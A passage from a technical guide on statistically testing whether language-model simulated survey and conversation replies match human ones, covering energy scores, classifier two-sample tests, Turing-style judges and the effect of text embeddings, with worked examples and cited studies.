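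Real embeddings are rarely this symmetrical, and a difference in mean embedding can still reveal a lot, but it is all the cosine version measures. Taking the square root of each cosine distance would fix this, since that gives Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the cosine version to measure how much changing a word in a prompt changes the responses. Its example code draws and embeds 40 responses by default.

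### Scoring a model against one person's answer

When a researcher writes a persona for each respondent, each persona comes with only one human answer, although the model can answer as that persona as many times as the budget allows. The energy score suits this situation. It rates a model's distribution Q against a single human answer x:

S(Q, x) = E|Y − x| − ½ E|Y − Y′|.

Lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign.) The first term penalises answers far from the person's, and the second gives credit for variety. To see why the second term is needed, let people answer 0, 1 and 2 equally often and compare two models:

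| Model | Average distance from a person's answer | Average energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 0, 1 and 2 equally often | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model that always answers 1 has the lower average distance, even though the other model matches the population perfectly. A study that reports only how close generated replies are to real ones can therefore rate a model higher for having no variety. Gneiting and Raftery find the same flaw in the average squared difference, which a forecaster can always lower by predicting the mean with certainty.

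A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The energy score with Euclidean distance is strictly proper, and the reason takes only three lines. Averaged over human answers X, the model's score is

E|X − Y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|.

If the population's own distribution were the forecast, the score would be

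E|X − X′| − ½ E|X − X′| = ½ E|X − X′|.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′| = ½ D².

So the model's expected excess score is half the squared energy distance, which is zero only for a perfect match. In the table, the excess is 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9, half the squared energy distance of 4/9 found earlier. With cosine distance, the score is still proper but not strictly proper, because any model with the right mean embedding gets the same expected score as a perfect match.

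*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that the average of a strictly proper score is lowest only when the forecast is right in essentially every context, even with one outcome per context. For answers coded 1 and 0, the energy score is the Brier score long used for weather forecasts, (q − x)², where q is the model's probability of yes and x is the person's answer. In the earlier example, the model gave 20 percent yes for a group where 80 percent of people say yes, and 80 percent yes for a group where 20 percent do, so the pooled answers matched. That model averages 0.52, a model that gives 50 percent yes for both groups averages 0.25, and the correct model averages 0.16.

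In practice, the researcher draws m replies per persona and replaces the expectations with averages, excluding self-pairs from the second term. Excluding them matters when m is small. With two draws and self-pairs included, the matching model in the table would average 0.67, the same as the model that always answers 1.

The calculation needs only samples, so it works for hosted models that return nothing but text. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains a language model on the energy score for this reason, and reports that scoring against a single target makes the result noisy. The paper reduces the noise by drawing more targets, which isn't possible when the target is a person's only reply, so the noise has to be averaged out over many people.

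### From a score to a p-value

To judge whether a model matches the human population, an average score of 0.44 has to be compared with the best achievable score, ½ E|X − X′|. Estimating that best score takes at least two human answers in the same context. With only one answer per context, a high score could come from a bad model or from people whose answers vary a lot.

Two models can still be compared, because the unknown best score cancels. An analyst can subtract one model's score from the other's for each respondent, then test whether the average difference is zero. Waghmare and Ziegel list several methods, including the Diebold-Mariano test from economic forecasting. When respondents are independent, a paired t-test is enough. With 400 respondents, a mean difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of the differences of 0.25, the standard error is 0.0125 and p is about 0.016. The better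 model could still be far from the population. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data.

The energy score is also fairly insensitive to correlations. If each response is a person's answers to a whole questionnaire, a model that matches the population's distribution of answers on each question but gets the correlations between answers wrong may score only slightly worse than one that gets both right.

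A p-value for the match itself requires a different comparison. Suppose the model gives 20 replies for each persona. If the model matches people with that profile, the human reply and the model's 20 are exchangeable, so each of the 21 is equally likely to be the human one. The researcher can pick one of the 21 at random for each persona, score it against the other 20, and average the scores over personas. Repeating this many times shows whether the average score of the actual human replies is unusual. The test should be two-sided, because a model whose replies vary too much makes the human replies unusually central, which lowers their scores. The test can miss a mismatch that raises scores for some personas and lowers them for others.

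### Allowing for irrelevant rewordings

All of these tests can detect differences that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, allowing only "yes" or "no". Writing "R.A." instead of "RA" moved the share of yes answers from about 87 to 95 percent. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero. The rejection was correct because the distributions differed, but a user would regard the two questions as the same.

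They therefore replaced the simple null hypothesis, that two prompts give the same distribution, with a composite one that covers a set of distributions. The user lists rewordings that ought to make no difference, such as adding "Professor" or changing "was a" to "worked as a". The null hypothesis is that the new prompt's probability of yes lies within the range these rewordings produce. The test samples m rewordings, estimates the share of yes answers for each from r replies, and finds the smallest gap between these shares and the new prompt's share. It rejects the null hypothesis if that gap exceeds a threshold.

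More rewordings cover the range better, but they also raise the chance that one estimate falls near the new prompt's share by accident, which lowers power. The procedure therefore sets the number of rewordings (m), the number of replies to each (r) and the threshold together. In one run with a budget of five million replies, it used 26 rewordings, 192,307 replies to each and a threshold of 0.085.

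This greatly reduced the unwanted rejections for "R.A.", while the test kept high power when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician". It could also detect the milder change to "geneticist", given a large enough budget. But the guarantee on false rejections at the 10 percent level applied only from two million replies. Its derivation also assumes that the rewordings' probabilities are spread evenly over their range, and they were not. The whole experiment used about 20 million replies and cost about $200.

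Acharyya and colleagues worked out the composite test only for yes-or-no answers. For free text, they ran an ordinary energy test of the simple null hypothesis that two distributions are equal. They asked Google's small gemma-2-2b-it model why Fisher was a great statistician, geneticist or eugenicist, and embedded the replies with a separate model. They repeated each test 1,000 times, comparing samples of 100 replies drawn from pools of 1,000 per prompt. The test rejected equality undesirably often when the prompts differed only in writing Fisher's initials as "RA" or "R.A." They left a composite version for text to future work.

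Both samples in this study came from a model. If one came from people instead, the null hypothesis might be that the share of people who answer yes lies within the range the model produces when its prompt is reworded. An erratic model would then pass more easily because its range is wider. A model whose yes answers range from 20 to 90 percent depending on the wording would be almost impossible to reject. For free text, a researcher can at least compute D² between the model's replies to different rewordings and report it beside D² between the model and people. If D² between the model and people is much larger for every wording, the choice among those wordings can't explain the mismatch.

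## Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart

Kernel and energy tests require a measure of similarity or distance chosen in advance, and a poor choice can hide a real difference. A classifier two-sample test instead learns from the data which features to use. The researcher trains a classifier on some of the answers to tell human answers from model answers, then tests it on answers it has not seen. If the human and model answers come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing on average. The classifier that separated synthetic census records from real ones worked this way, though without a p-value.

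### The test in five steps

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the test for equal numbers of human and model answers:

1. Label every human answer 0 and every model answer 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part. For any answer z it returns f(z), an estimate of the probability that z came from the model.
4. On the test part, guess "model" when f(z) is above ½ and "human" otherwise. The test statistic is the accuracy, or the share of correct guesses.
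5. Compute a p-value from the distribution that the accuracy has when the null hypothesis is true.

Under the null hypothesis, an answer contains no information about its label, so each guess is right with probability ½, whatever the classifier has learned. The number of correct guesses among n test answers therefore follows a binomial distribution with success probability ½. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 200 test answers, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if at least 113 guesses, or 56.5 percent, are correct.

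A bad classifier makes this test weak but not invalid. The researcher can try as many classifiers and settings as they like, as long as they choose among them using only the training data.

For the power, suppose that the classifier's long-run accuracy on new answers is ½ + ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the test rejects with probability of about

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and z is 1.645 for a 5 percent test. Take a true accuracy of 55 percent, so ε = 0.05. With 200 test answers the numerator is 0.707 − 0.822 = −0.115 and the denominator is 0.497, which gives Φ(−0.23), or about 41 percent. With 1,000 test answers it is Φ(1.53), or about 94 percent. (The exact binomial cut-off lowers the 41 percent to about 36, because 113 is slightly above the cut-off in the normal approximation.)

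The crime question has this difficulty. Its total variation of 0.10 limits even the best classifier to 55 percent accuracy, by the formula used for the census records. That classifier guesses "model" for "somewhat safe" and "human" for every other answer. A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD because it also sets a lower limit on the total variation.

The binomial null assumes that chance accuracy is 50 percent, so the test needs equal numbers of human and model answers. With 200 human and 2,000 model answers, a classifier that labels every answer "model" is right 91 percent of the time. All of a respondent's answers should also go in the same set, either training or test, and each respondent in the test set should count as one item. If a respondent's answers appear in both sets, the classifier can learn to recognise that person or persona and beat chance even if the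 model matches the population perfectly.

### What the split costs

The 41 percent power is for a classifier that already has the best rule. Suppose instead that a researcher has 200 answers each from the model and the human sample, and trains the classifier on half of them. With 100 training answers from each, the classifier will usually learn that "somewhat safe" points to the model, because the gap is 10 points. But for "not at all safe", where the gap is only 2 points, it will pick the wrong side about a quarter of the time. Averaged over such mistakes, the power falls to roughly 28 percent, compared with 39 percent for the chi-squared test, which uses all 400 answers.

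Using more of the answers for training would improve the classifier but leave fewer for the test. A simple classifier needs less training data, but it misses complicated differences that a flexible one could find. For a question with four options, splitting the answers between training and testing isn't worthwhile, because counting how often each option was chosen already captures all the information in them.

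The method is more attractive when nobody knows which features matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried it on 5,903 papers from a machine-learning conference, testing whether papers on two topics, such as Bayesian inference and neuroscience, had different distributions. At the 1 percent significance level, with between 138 and 394 test papers, a small neural network had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of topics, while the power of an MMD test ranged from 0.876 to 1.00.

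How much power does a researcher lose by going through prediction at all? Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked this out for one case. Both distributions are Gaussian in d dimensions with the same known covariance, so only their means can differ. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the samples with a flat boundary. Let n be the size of each sample and Ψ the distance between the means in standard-deviation units. When the difference is weak, the best power that any test can guarantee is about

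Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − z),

and the power from the discriminant's accuracy is about

Φ(nΨ²/√(16πd) − z).

Both formulas depend on the same quantity, nΨ²/√d, so the accuracy test needs more answers only by a constant factor. This is surprising, because finding a boundary in d dimensions seems much harder than deciding whether two samples differ. As written, the formulas imply a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5. But the derivation uses a variance of 1/(2n) for the accuracy, and an average over n test answers has a variance of only 1/(4n). Correcting this reduces the factor to √π, or about 1.8. With 200 respondents, that is still like discarding more than 80 of them. The proof covers only Gaussian data, so the factor for embedded survey replies could be quite different.

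### Using probabilities instead of guesses

Accuracy treats a guess made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. Suppose that 4 percent of a model's replies contain a stock phrase that people never use, and that its other replies are indistinguishable from human ones. In a test set of 500 human and 500 model replies, about 20 contain the phrase. The classifier gets those right and guesses on the other 980, so it classifies about 510 of the 1,000 correctly, which gives a p-value of 0.27.

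The same classifier gives much stronger evidence from the same data if we compare the average of f(z) over the model's replies with the average over people's. The value of f(z) is near 1 for the 20 replies with the phrase and near ½ for the rest, so the model's average is higher mainly because of those 20. If we shuffle the labels, all 20 land on the model's side only about once in a million times.

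Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, give the general argument. Let p(z) be the true probability that an answer z from the pooled data is human, with n human and m model answers in the pool. Bayes' theorem gives

log[p(z)/(1 − p(z))] − log(n/m) = log[P(z)/Q(z)].

The right-hand side is the log of the likelihood ratio, which is the basis of the most powerful test when P and Q are known. A classifier that estimates p(z) well therefore also estimates this ratio, without a separate model of P or Q. The test statistic is the average of the left-hand side over the human answers.

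Their procedure uses all the data for both training and testing, so they have to retrain the classifier after every shuffle of the labels, as with a kernel trained without a split. They also prove that the test becomes as powerful as possible in the limit if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere. They call this condition "somewhat strong and artificial", and the result is of little use for judging the test's power in a survey of 200 people.

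Their simulations compared two Gaussian distributions with different means, using 100 observations from each and 100 numbers per observation. Every accuracy test had less power than the probability test with the same type of classifier. An MMD test, which uses a kernel, was also among the most powerful, so classifier tests are not always more powerful than kernel tests.

Retraining 200 times takes little compute for a random forest but a lot for a large neural network. An option that needs less compute is to keep the split, train once, and shuffle only the labels of the test answers. The statistic can be the average log odds or the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random model answer gets a higher f(z) than a random human answer. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to chance. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold of ½ or on equal sample sizes.

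### Classifiers applied to people and models

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open-weight models to reply to social media posts as particular users would. The sample covered 250 users of X, 492 users of a Reddit politics forum, and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts, with 20 replies for each. The prompt included a description of the user that ChatGPT-4o had written from earlier replies. They then mixed the generated replies with an equal number of human ones and trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to tell them apart.

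This standard method was at least 85 percent accurate on held-out replies for every model and platform, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.70. Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones.

They next tried to make the replies less detectable. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The written description of the user barely helped, and fine-tuning made some models easier to detect. With the best of these set-ups, accuracy was 75 to 85 percent for most base models. Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a separate classifier rated most human typically lowered it by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues summarise the accuracy after calibration as 70 to 80 percent.

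Lower classifier accuracy did not mean that the generated replies were closer in meaning to the real ones. On Bluesky, the median similarity in meaning between a generated reply and the user's real one fell from 0.34 with the standard prompt to 0.28 with the best set-up. Choosing among 20 replies also means that the test evaluates the model together with a selector, rather than the model alone.

Eight of these nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of its own time and weaker evidence about today's. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 newer user simulators, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. They included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1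 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters.

The researchers took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, had a language model extract each user's goal, and gave that goal to the simulator. Another model described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests and how polite they were. The researchers embedded these descriptions and trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on 80 percent of the embeddings to tell real users from simulated ones. Its accuracy on the remaining 20 percent ranged from 90.92 to 99.63 percent across the simulators. Even the lowest figure implies a total variation of at least 0.82 between the two sets of embeddings.

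With 2,000 test conversations, an accuracy of 52 percent would have been significant, so the p-values here are tiny and add nothing to the accuracies. The descriptions also give some idea of what went wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the simulator missed behaviours such as terse messages and authoritative directives, and exaggerated others such as thanks, greetings and farewells.

A stronger model does not seem to solve the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a judge separating human conversations from ones simulated by Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy 42.3 points from chance, or 92.3 percent if the judge was usually right. A 9-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the simulation task did slightly better, at 38.7 points from chance, although Claude Opus 5 scored higher on similarity of style.

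Classifiers can also tell models from people by numerical answers alone. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work, answering each item with a number on a scale. A simple classifier separated every model's questionnaires from those of the 263 human respondents, with a median AUC of 0.99. With an AUC that high, some threshold gives at least 93 percent accuracy on equal numbers of human and model questionnaires. One likely clue is that the models used less of the scale. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people.

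All of these classifiers were trained on output from the model they were testing. *Just Be Human (2026)* instead describes a classifier that is trained on data from people and several language models, then applied to a model that was not in the training data. This design is suitable for blocking bots on a website. It is too lenient for showing that a model matches people, because the new model could differ from people in a way that none of the training models do.

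### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered the main problem with this method when they tested computer-generated photographs. Their classifiers told real from generated images almost perfectly, however good or bad the images looked, because the image generators had left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. The tests correctly found that the real and generated samples differed, but the classifiers' accuracy was useless for judging which generator was better. The scores separated good generators from poor ones only after the researchers passed the images through a network trained on natural photographs.

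Length is the most obvious equivalent in text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), model-written answers to an open survey question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for people. Model answers can also be shorter, and *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports averages of 9.1 words for synthetic answers and 13.3 for human ones. Pagan and colleagues told their models to write a single sentence, though no human user had received that instruction, and word count was among the most useful features for detecting the models on Bluesky and Reddit. Part of their high detection accuracy may therefore come from the prompt.

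A classifier can also detect differences in how the two samples were processed. A survey platform might cut replies at 255 characters or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, while the model's replies are left unchanged. The user-simulator study has a less obvious version of this problem, because its simulated users talked to an assistant based on Qwen3.5 while the real users had talked to older assistants. People would presumably behave somewhat differently with a newer assistant, so the classifier may partly have detected the change of assistant.

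Zerhoudi (2026), in *SIMEVAL-IR*, a toolkit for evaluating simulated users of search engines, requires four controls beside every classifier score:

| Control | What the classifier gets | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Which data fields are present, with no behaviour | An AUC above chance means the file format reveals the source |
| Permuted labels | The usual features with randomly shuffled labels | An AUC above chance points to a fault in the evaluation |
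| Structure only | Statistics on the sequence of actions | Shows how far the pattern of actions alone separates the samples |
| Length masked | Everything except session length | A large fall in AUC means that length did much of the work |

Zerhoudi treats the main AUC as a real difference in behaviour only if the metadata and permuted-label controls both stay below 0.55, and otherwise discards it. The structure and length controls have no threshold because they only help explain a score that has passed the first two.

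With small samples, the AUC can exceed the 0.55 limit by chance. If the test set has 100 human and 100 model items, the AUC under random labels has a standard error of about 0.04, so a faultless evaluation would exceed 0.55 in about one run in nine. Averaging the AUC over many shuffles fixes this for the permuted labels.

Zerhoudi applied the controls to four simulators and two collections of real search sessions. The metadata control never exceeded 0.50 and the permuted-label control never exceeded 0.55. The main AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.804 on one collection and from 0.822 to 0.919 on the other, so the classifier had probably found real differences in behaviour. (None of the four was an actual language model, although one was a stylised imitation of how such a model might click.)

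The same controls adapt easily to survey replies. Metadata would include timestamps, missing answers and character encoding, and the researcher could control for length by comparing only replies with similar word counts. The researcher could also reasonably add a human-to-human control by running half of the human replies through the software that processes the model's output and checking that a classifier can't separate them from the other half.

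A classifier that uses metadata such as timestamps tests the wrong thing, because metadata is not part of what anyone said. Length, however, is a real property of the replies, so if the model writes longer answers than people do, the two distributions of text differ. Masking length changes the claim from "the replies match" to "the replies match apart from their length". Even with length masked, a difference in style can be mistaken for a difference in opinion.

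A score that passes every control may still fail to predict whether a simulator is useful. Zerhoudi tested whether simulators that were harder to detect also ranked search systems more like human assessments did. Over 48 runs, the classifier's AUC had a correlation of 0.09 with ranking quality. A simple distance between click-depth distributions was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.43. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) similarly found that ranking simulators by scores for human-like dialogue gave a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduced an AI agent's successes and failures with real users.

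### Why picking the more human text is not enough

Many studies replace the trained classifier with a judge, a person or a language model, who sees one human and one generated text and picks the one that seems more human. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares a real user's reply with a generated one and judges which one the user wrote. If judges pick the model's text at least half the time, researchers often say the model has passed a Turing test.

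Asking a judge which of two answers, one from a model and one from a person, is more human does not test whether the two distributions match. Suppose people answer a question with A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the judge always picks the more common answer, tossing a coin if both are the same. A model that matches the population exactly wins 50 percent of the time. A model that always answers A wins 75 percent of the time, because it beats the half of people who say B or C and wins half the coin tosses against the rest.

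A trained classifier would detect the model that always answers A. It would learn that A is twice as common in the model's sample as in the human one, label A responses "model" and B and C responses "human", and be right 75 percent of the time. The judge detects the same difference but counts it in the model's favour.

A 50 percent win rate doesn't prove that the model matches people either. A model that answers A about 62 percent of the time, C about 38 percent and B never would also win half of its comparisons, yet its total variation distance from the human distribution would be 0.30.

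Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, used a formal version of this contest. With pₖ as the share of people who choose option k and qₖ as the model's share, the win rate is

W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ > pₗ},

where the last factor is 1 if option k is more common among people than option l, and 0 otherwise. Ties count as failures to win, so in the example the model that always says A scores 0.50 and people matched against other people score 0.31.

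One study compared eight language models with decision models, a newer type of AI model that returns a probability for each option on a list. In a set of classic economic games, several language models had higher win rates than people had against other people, but they were also further from the human distribution. In 79 of 80 comparisons between a language model and one of the leading decision models, the decision model had a significantly smaller Wasserstein distance from people. A researcher who used only the win rate would have chosen the wrong type of model to represent human variety.

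The same thing can happen with whole simulated populations. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that simulated people answering a personality questionnaire clustered in a few groups near the centre of the human distribution, with nobody in the tails. Each of them could look typical to a judge who saw them one at a time.

Judges also vary in skill. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out that a Turing test may reveal more about the interrogator's limits than about the machine, since a better interrogator might detect a machine that this one missed. In *DIAL* (2025), the researchers' colleagues compared 100 pairs of real and simulated sessions per simulator. Their judgements varied widely and depended on how well they knew each simulator's quirks.

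A pass is even less informative when the test has few games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland over 36 games. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. By the power formula above, judges with a true accuracy of 60 percent would score significantly above chance in only about 31 percent of studies with 33 verdicts. Each verdict also concerned a single conversation, so even a thousand games would not show whether the model's conversations vary as much as people's do.

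*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) objects to claims that language models have passed the Turing test. In one case it cites, judges took a GPT model for the human 70 percent of the time. The paper argues that the judges could tell the two apart quite well but attached the wrong labels, since the figure would have been close to 50 percent if the texts had been indistinguishable. The best strategy for a model in such a contest is to always give the most human-seeming response, which real people do not do.

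Their remedy is a classifier that works on the distributions of real and simulated responses, so that it can detect any lack of variety in the simulated ones. They also want the classifier retrained after every change to the model. A developer who keeps tuning a model against a fixed classifier may only teach it to avoid the particular clues that classifier uses. For the same reason, the final test should use a new classifier and human answers that were not used in the tuning.

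A classifier can also look at several answers at once. In the example above, a classifier that sees a single answer can be right at most 75 percent of the time. Suppose it instead sees five answers from the same source, either five different people or five runs of the model. The model always produces five A's, and people do so in only one group in 32, so the best possible accuracy rises to about 98 percent. Grouping leaves a fifth as many test items, and it adds no information that a good statistic on the separate answers would miss. But it lets a judge, human or machine, notice the repetition without having been trained on the two samples.

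## How the representation of text decides what is tested

Before a test can compare free-text replies, something has to turn each reply into numbers or categories. Call this conversion φ. It might be an embedding model that returns a vector, or a researcher who writes "mentions rent" beside every reply that does. If y is a random human reply, φ(P) is the distribution of φ(y), and φ(Q) is the same for the model's replies. A test on the converted replies has the null hypothesis

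H₀: φ(P) = φ(Q).

The hypothesis φ(P) = φ(Q) is weaker than P = Q. If P = Q, then φ(P) = φ(Q) for every φ, so a valid rejection on embeddings is also evidence against P = Q. But φ(P) and φ(Q) can be equal when P and Q differ. Suppose φ is the number of words in a reply. If everyone writes "I support the project" and the model always writes "I oppose the project", φ(P) and φ(Q) are identical, because every reply has four words. A characteristic kernel doesn't help, because it only ensures that a zero MMD implies φ(P) = φ(Q), which does not imply P = Q.

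Rejections can also mislead. Suppose 60 percent of residents support a housing project and all residents write casually ("yeah build it"). Model A writes formally and supports the project in 60 percent of its replies. Model B writes casually and supports it in 90 percent.

| Total variation from residents | Stance only | Style only | Stance and style together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
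| Model B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

A test on stance would almost always pass Model A and, given enough replies, reject Model B. A test on style would do the opposite. Both rejections would be correct, but if the claim is that a model reproduces the residents' views, a rejection based on style is not evidence against that claim.

Real embedding models give almost every text its own vector, so in principle enough data would reveal any difference between the model's replies and the human ones. But the embedding also determines how far apart replies lie, and with a few hundred replies, these distances largely determine which differences a test can find.

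### The same essays in two embeddings

Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) describe *emb-diversity*, a software tool for measuring how varied a collection of texts is. They compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. They embedded each essay with two models, a semantic model that places texts with similar meanings close together and a style model that places texts written in similar ways close together.

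| Mean distance between two essays | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic embedding | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style embedding | 0.348 | 0.089 |

With only the semantic embedding, a researcher would conclude that the two sets are equally varied. In the style embedding, the models' essays are about a quarter as far apart as people's. (The two rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

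The near-equality in the first row doesn't establish a semantic match. These averages are two of the energy distance's three terms, and the missing one is the distance between the two sets. Two sets could be equally spread out and still argue for opposite conclusions. The shared topics may also explain much of the agreement, since essays on different topics lie far apart whoever wrote them. The second row is stronger evidence, in this case of a difference, because identical distributions have the same mean pairwise distance and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large with 800 essays in each set.

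A style embedding keeps features such as punctuation and formality and is meant to discard the subject matter. It suits a claim that a model writes as people do, but it can mislead when the claim is about opinions. A test that uses it may reject a model with the right opinions because the model uses too many commas. The test may also detect a difference in opinion but show it only as a difference in style. For example, if opponents of a project write shorter and angrier replies than supporters, a model that produces too few opposing replies will also differ in style.

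### What sentence embeddings miss

Semantic embeddings are the usual choice for comparing opinions. They preserve the topic well and discard much of the exact wording, but they handle negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to Euclidean distances of 0.60 and about 0.35, so rewording the sentence moved it about 1.7 times as far as reversing its meaning. None of the nine models in this example placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation.

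Cao then used a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in about 52 percent of cases, averaged over the embedding models. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, this happened about 23 percent of the time.

The likely cause is how these models learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that they infer a word's meaning from the words around it, which makes them insensitive to negation and opposites. "Support" and "oppose", for example, appear in much the same sentences.

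A test on such embeddings can still detect a difference in opinion. If "not" shifts the vectors in a fairly consistent direction, the shift may be detectable in the averages of a few hundred replies. But variation in wording adds noise, so the test will usually have less power than a simple count of supporters and opponents. As a remedy, Cao gives more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases in a set of training examples. A permutation test on the reweighted embeddings remains valid because the training examples are separate from the replies under test.

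The embedder's training data also matters. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports results on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. When the researchers trained the embedder on two of the topics and tested it on the third, its rank correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower. A survey about a local zoning dispute probably covers a topic unfamiliar to any embedder. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) found that a distance designed for opinions usually separated the two sides of a debate better than general-purpose text distances.

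Most embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so a long reply that opens with concessions and ends in opposition could lose its conclusion. Su and colleagues' tool can embed long texts in chunks and combine the results.

A difference in language can hide all other differences between the samples. If a third of residents answer in Spanish and the model always answers in English, an embedder trained mainly on English may separate the samples by language alone. Translating both samples would prevent this but would also remove most of the style. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to match human responses, instead groups replies by language, length and type of conversation, and defines a separate human reference for each group.

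A null result also depends on the embedder. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, removed one piece of information at a time from prompts for 75 tutoring situations and tested whether the embedded replies changed. Only one of 15 tests was significant (p = 0.035), and they concluded that the models barely adapt to students. But the tests could only detect changes that affect one OpenAI embedder's output. The way the tests shuffled the data may also have hidden changes. The real data paired two replies to the same situation, whereas the shuffled data mostly paired replies to different situations, whose embeddings tend to be further apart. That would explain why 12 of the 15 p-values were above 0.7.

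### Words and themes

Counts of words or short word sequences (n-grams), which many string kernels also use, keep the vocabulary but discard most of the word order. They work well when each side of a debate has its own terms. In the opinion-distance study, for example, "collective bargaining" appeared in 60 percent of the claims on one side of a trade-union debate and in none on the other. Counts work badly when people express the same view in many different words, or when the only difference is a "not" among hundreds of other words.

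Model replies can look more or less varied than human ones, depending on how the text is represented. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, researchers asked crowdworkers how drone operators should handle their data. They identified probable model-written answers from copying and pasting and from participants' admissions, so people apparently got these answers from chatbots, and the researchers did not sample them directly from a known model. The analysis covered 199 participants, 46 of them suspected of using a model.

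| Measure | Suspected model answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median themes per answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average word overlap between answers (Jaccard) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Average cosine similarity between answers | 0.535 | 0.347 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The model-written answers each covered more themes but resembled each other more, in both words and embeddings. Length may explain part of this, because the model-written answers were more than twice as long, and long answers have more chances to share common words and themes.

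The mix of themes also differed. Requests for data deletion appeared in 29.6 percent of the human answers and 11.1 percent of the suspected model answers. Neither similarity score could have detected this difference, because both measure how alike the answers are, not which requests they contain.

### Codes and stance scales

Coding replies by theme turns free text into counts, so the tests for multiple-choice answers can be used. Anything the codebook doesn't cover is lost, including how strongly someone feels. If a reply can have several codes, a permutation test should shuffle whole replies rather than individual codes, because codes from the same reply are not independent.

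Coders also disagree. The two researchers in the drone study reached a concordance of 0.65 before they discussed and settled their differences. If coders can tell which replies came from a model, their expectations may affect the codes, so they should code human and model replies mixed together and unlabelled.

A language model can do the coding at much lower cost. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers a survey question in free text and then assigns that answer to one of the survey's options. For a comparison with people, the same model has to classify the human replies too, and the comparison is still unreliable if the model makes different errors on the two samples.

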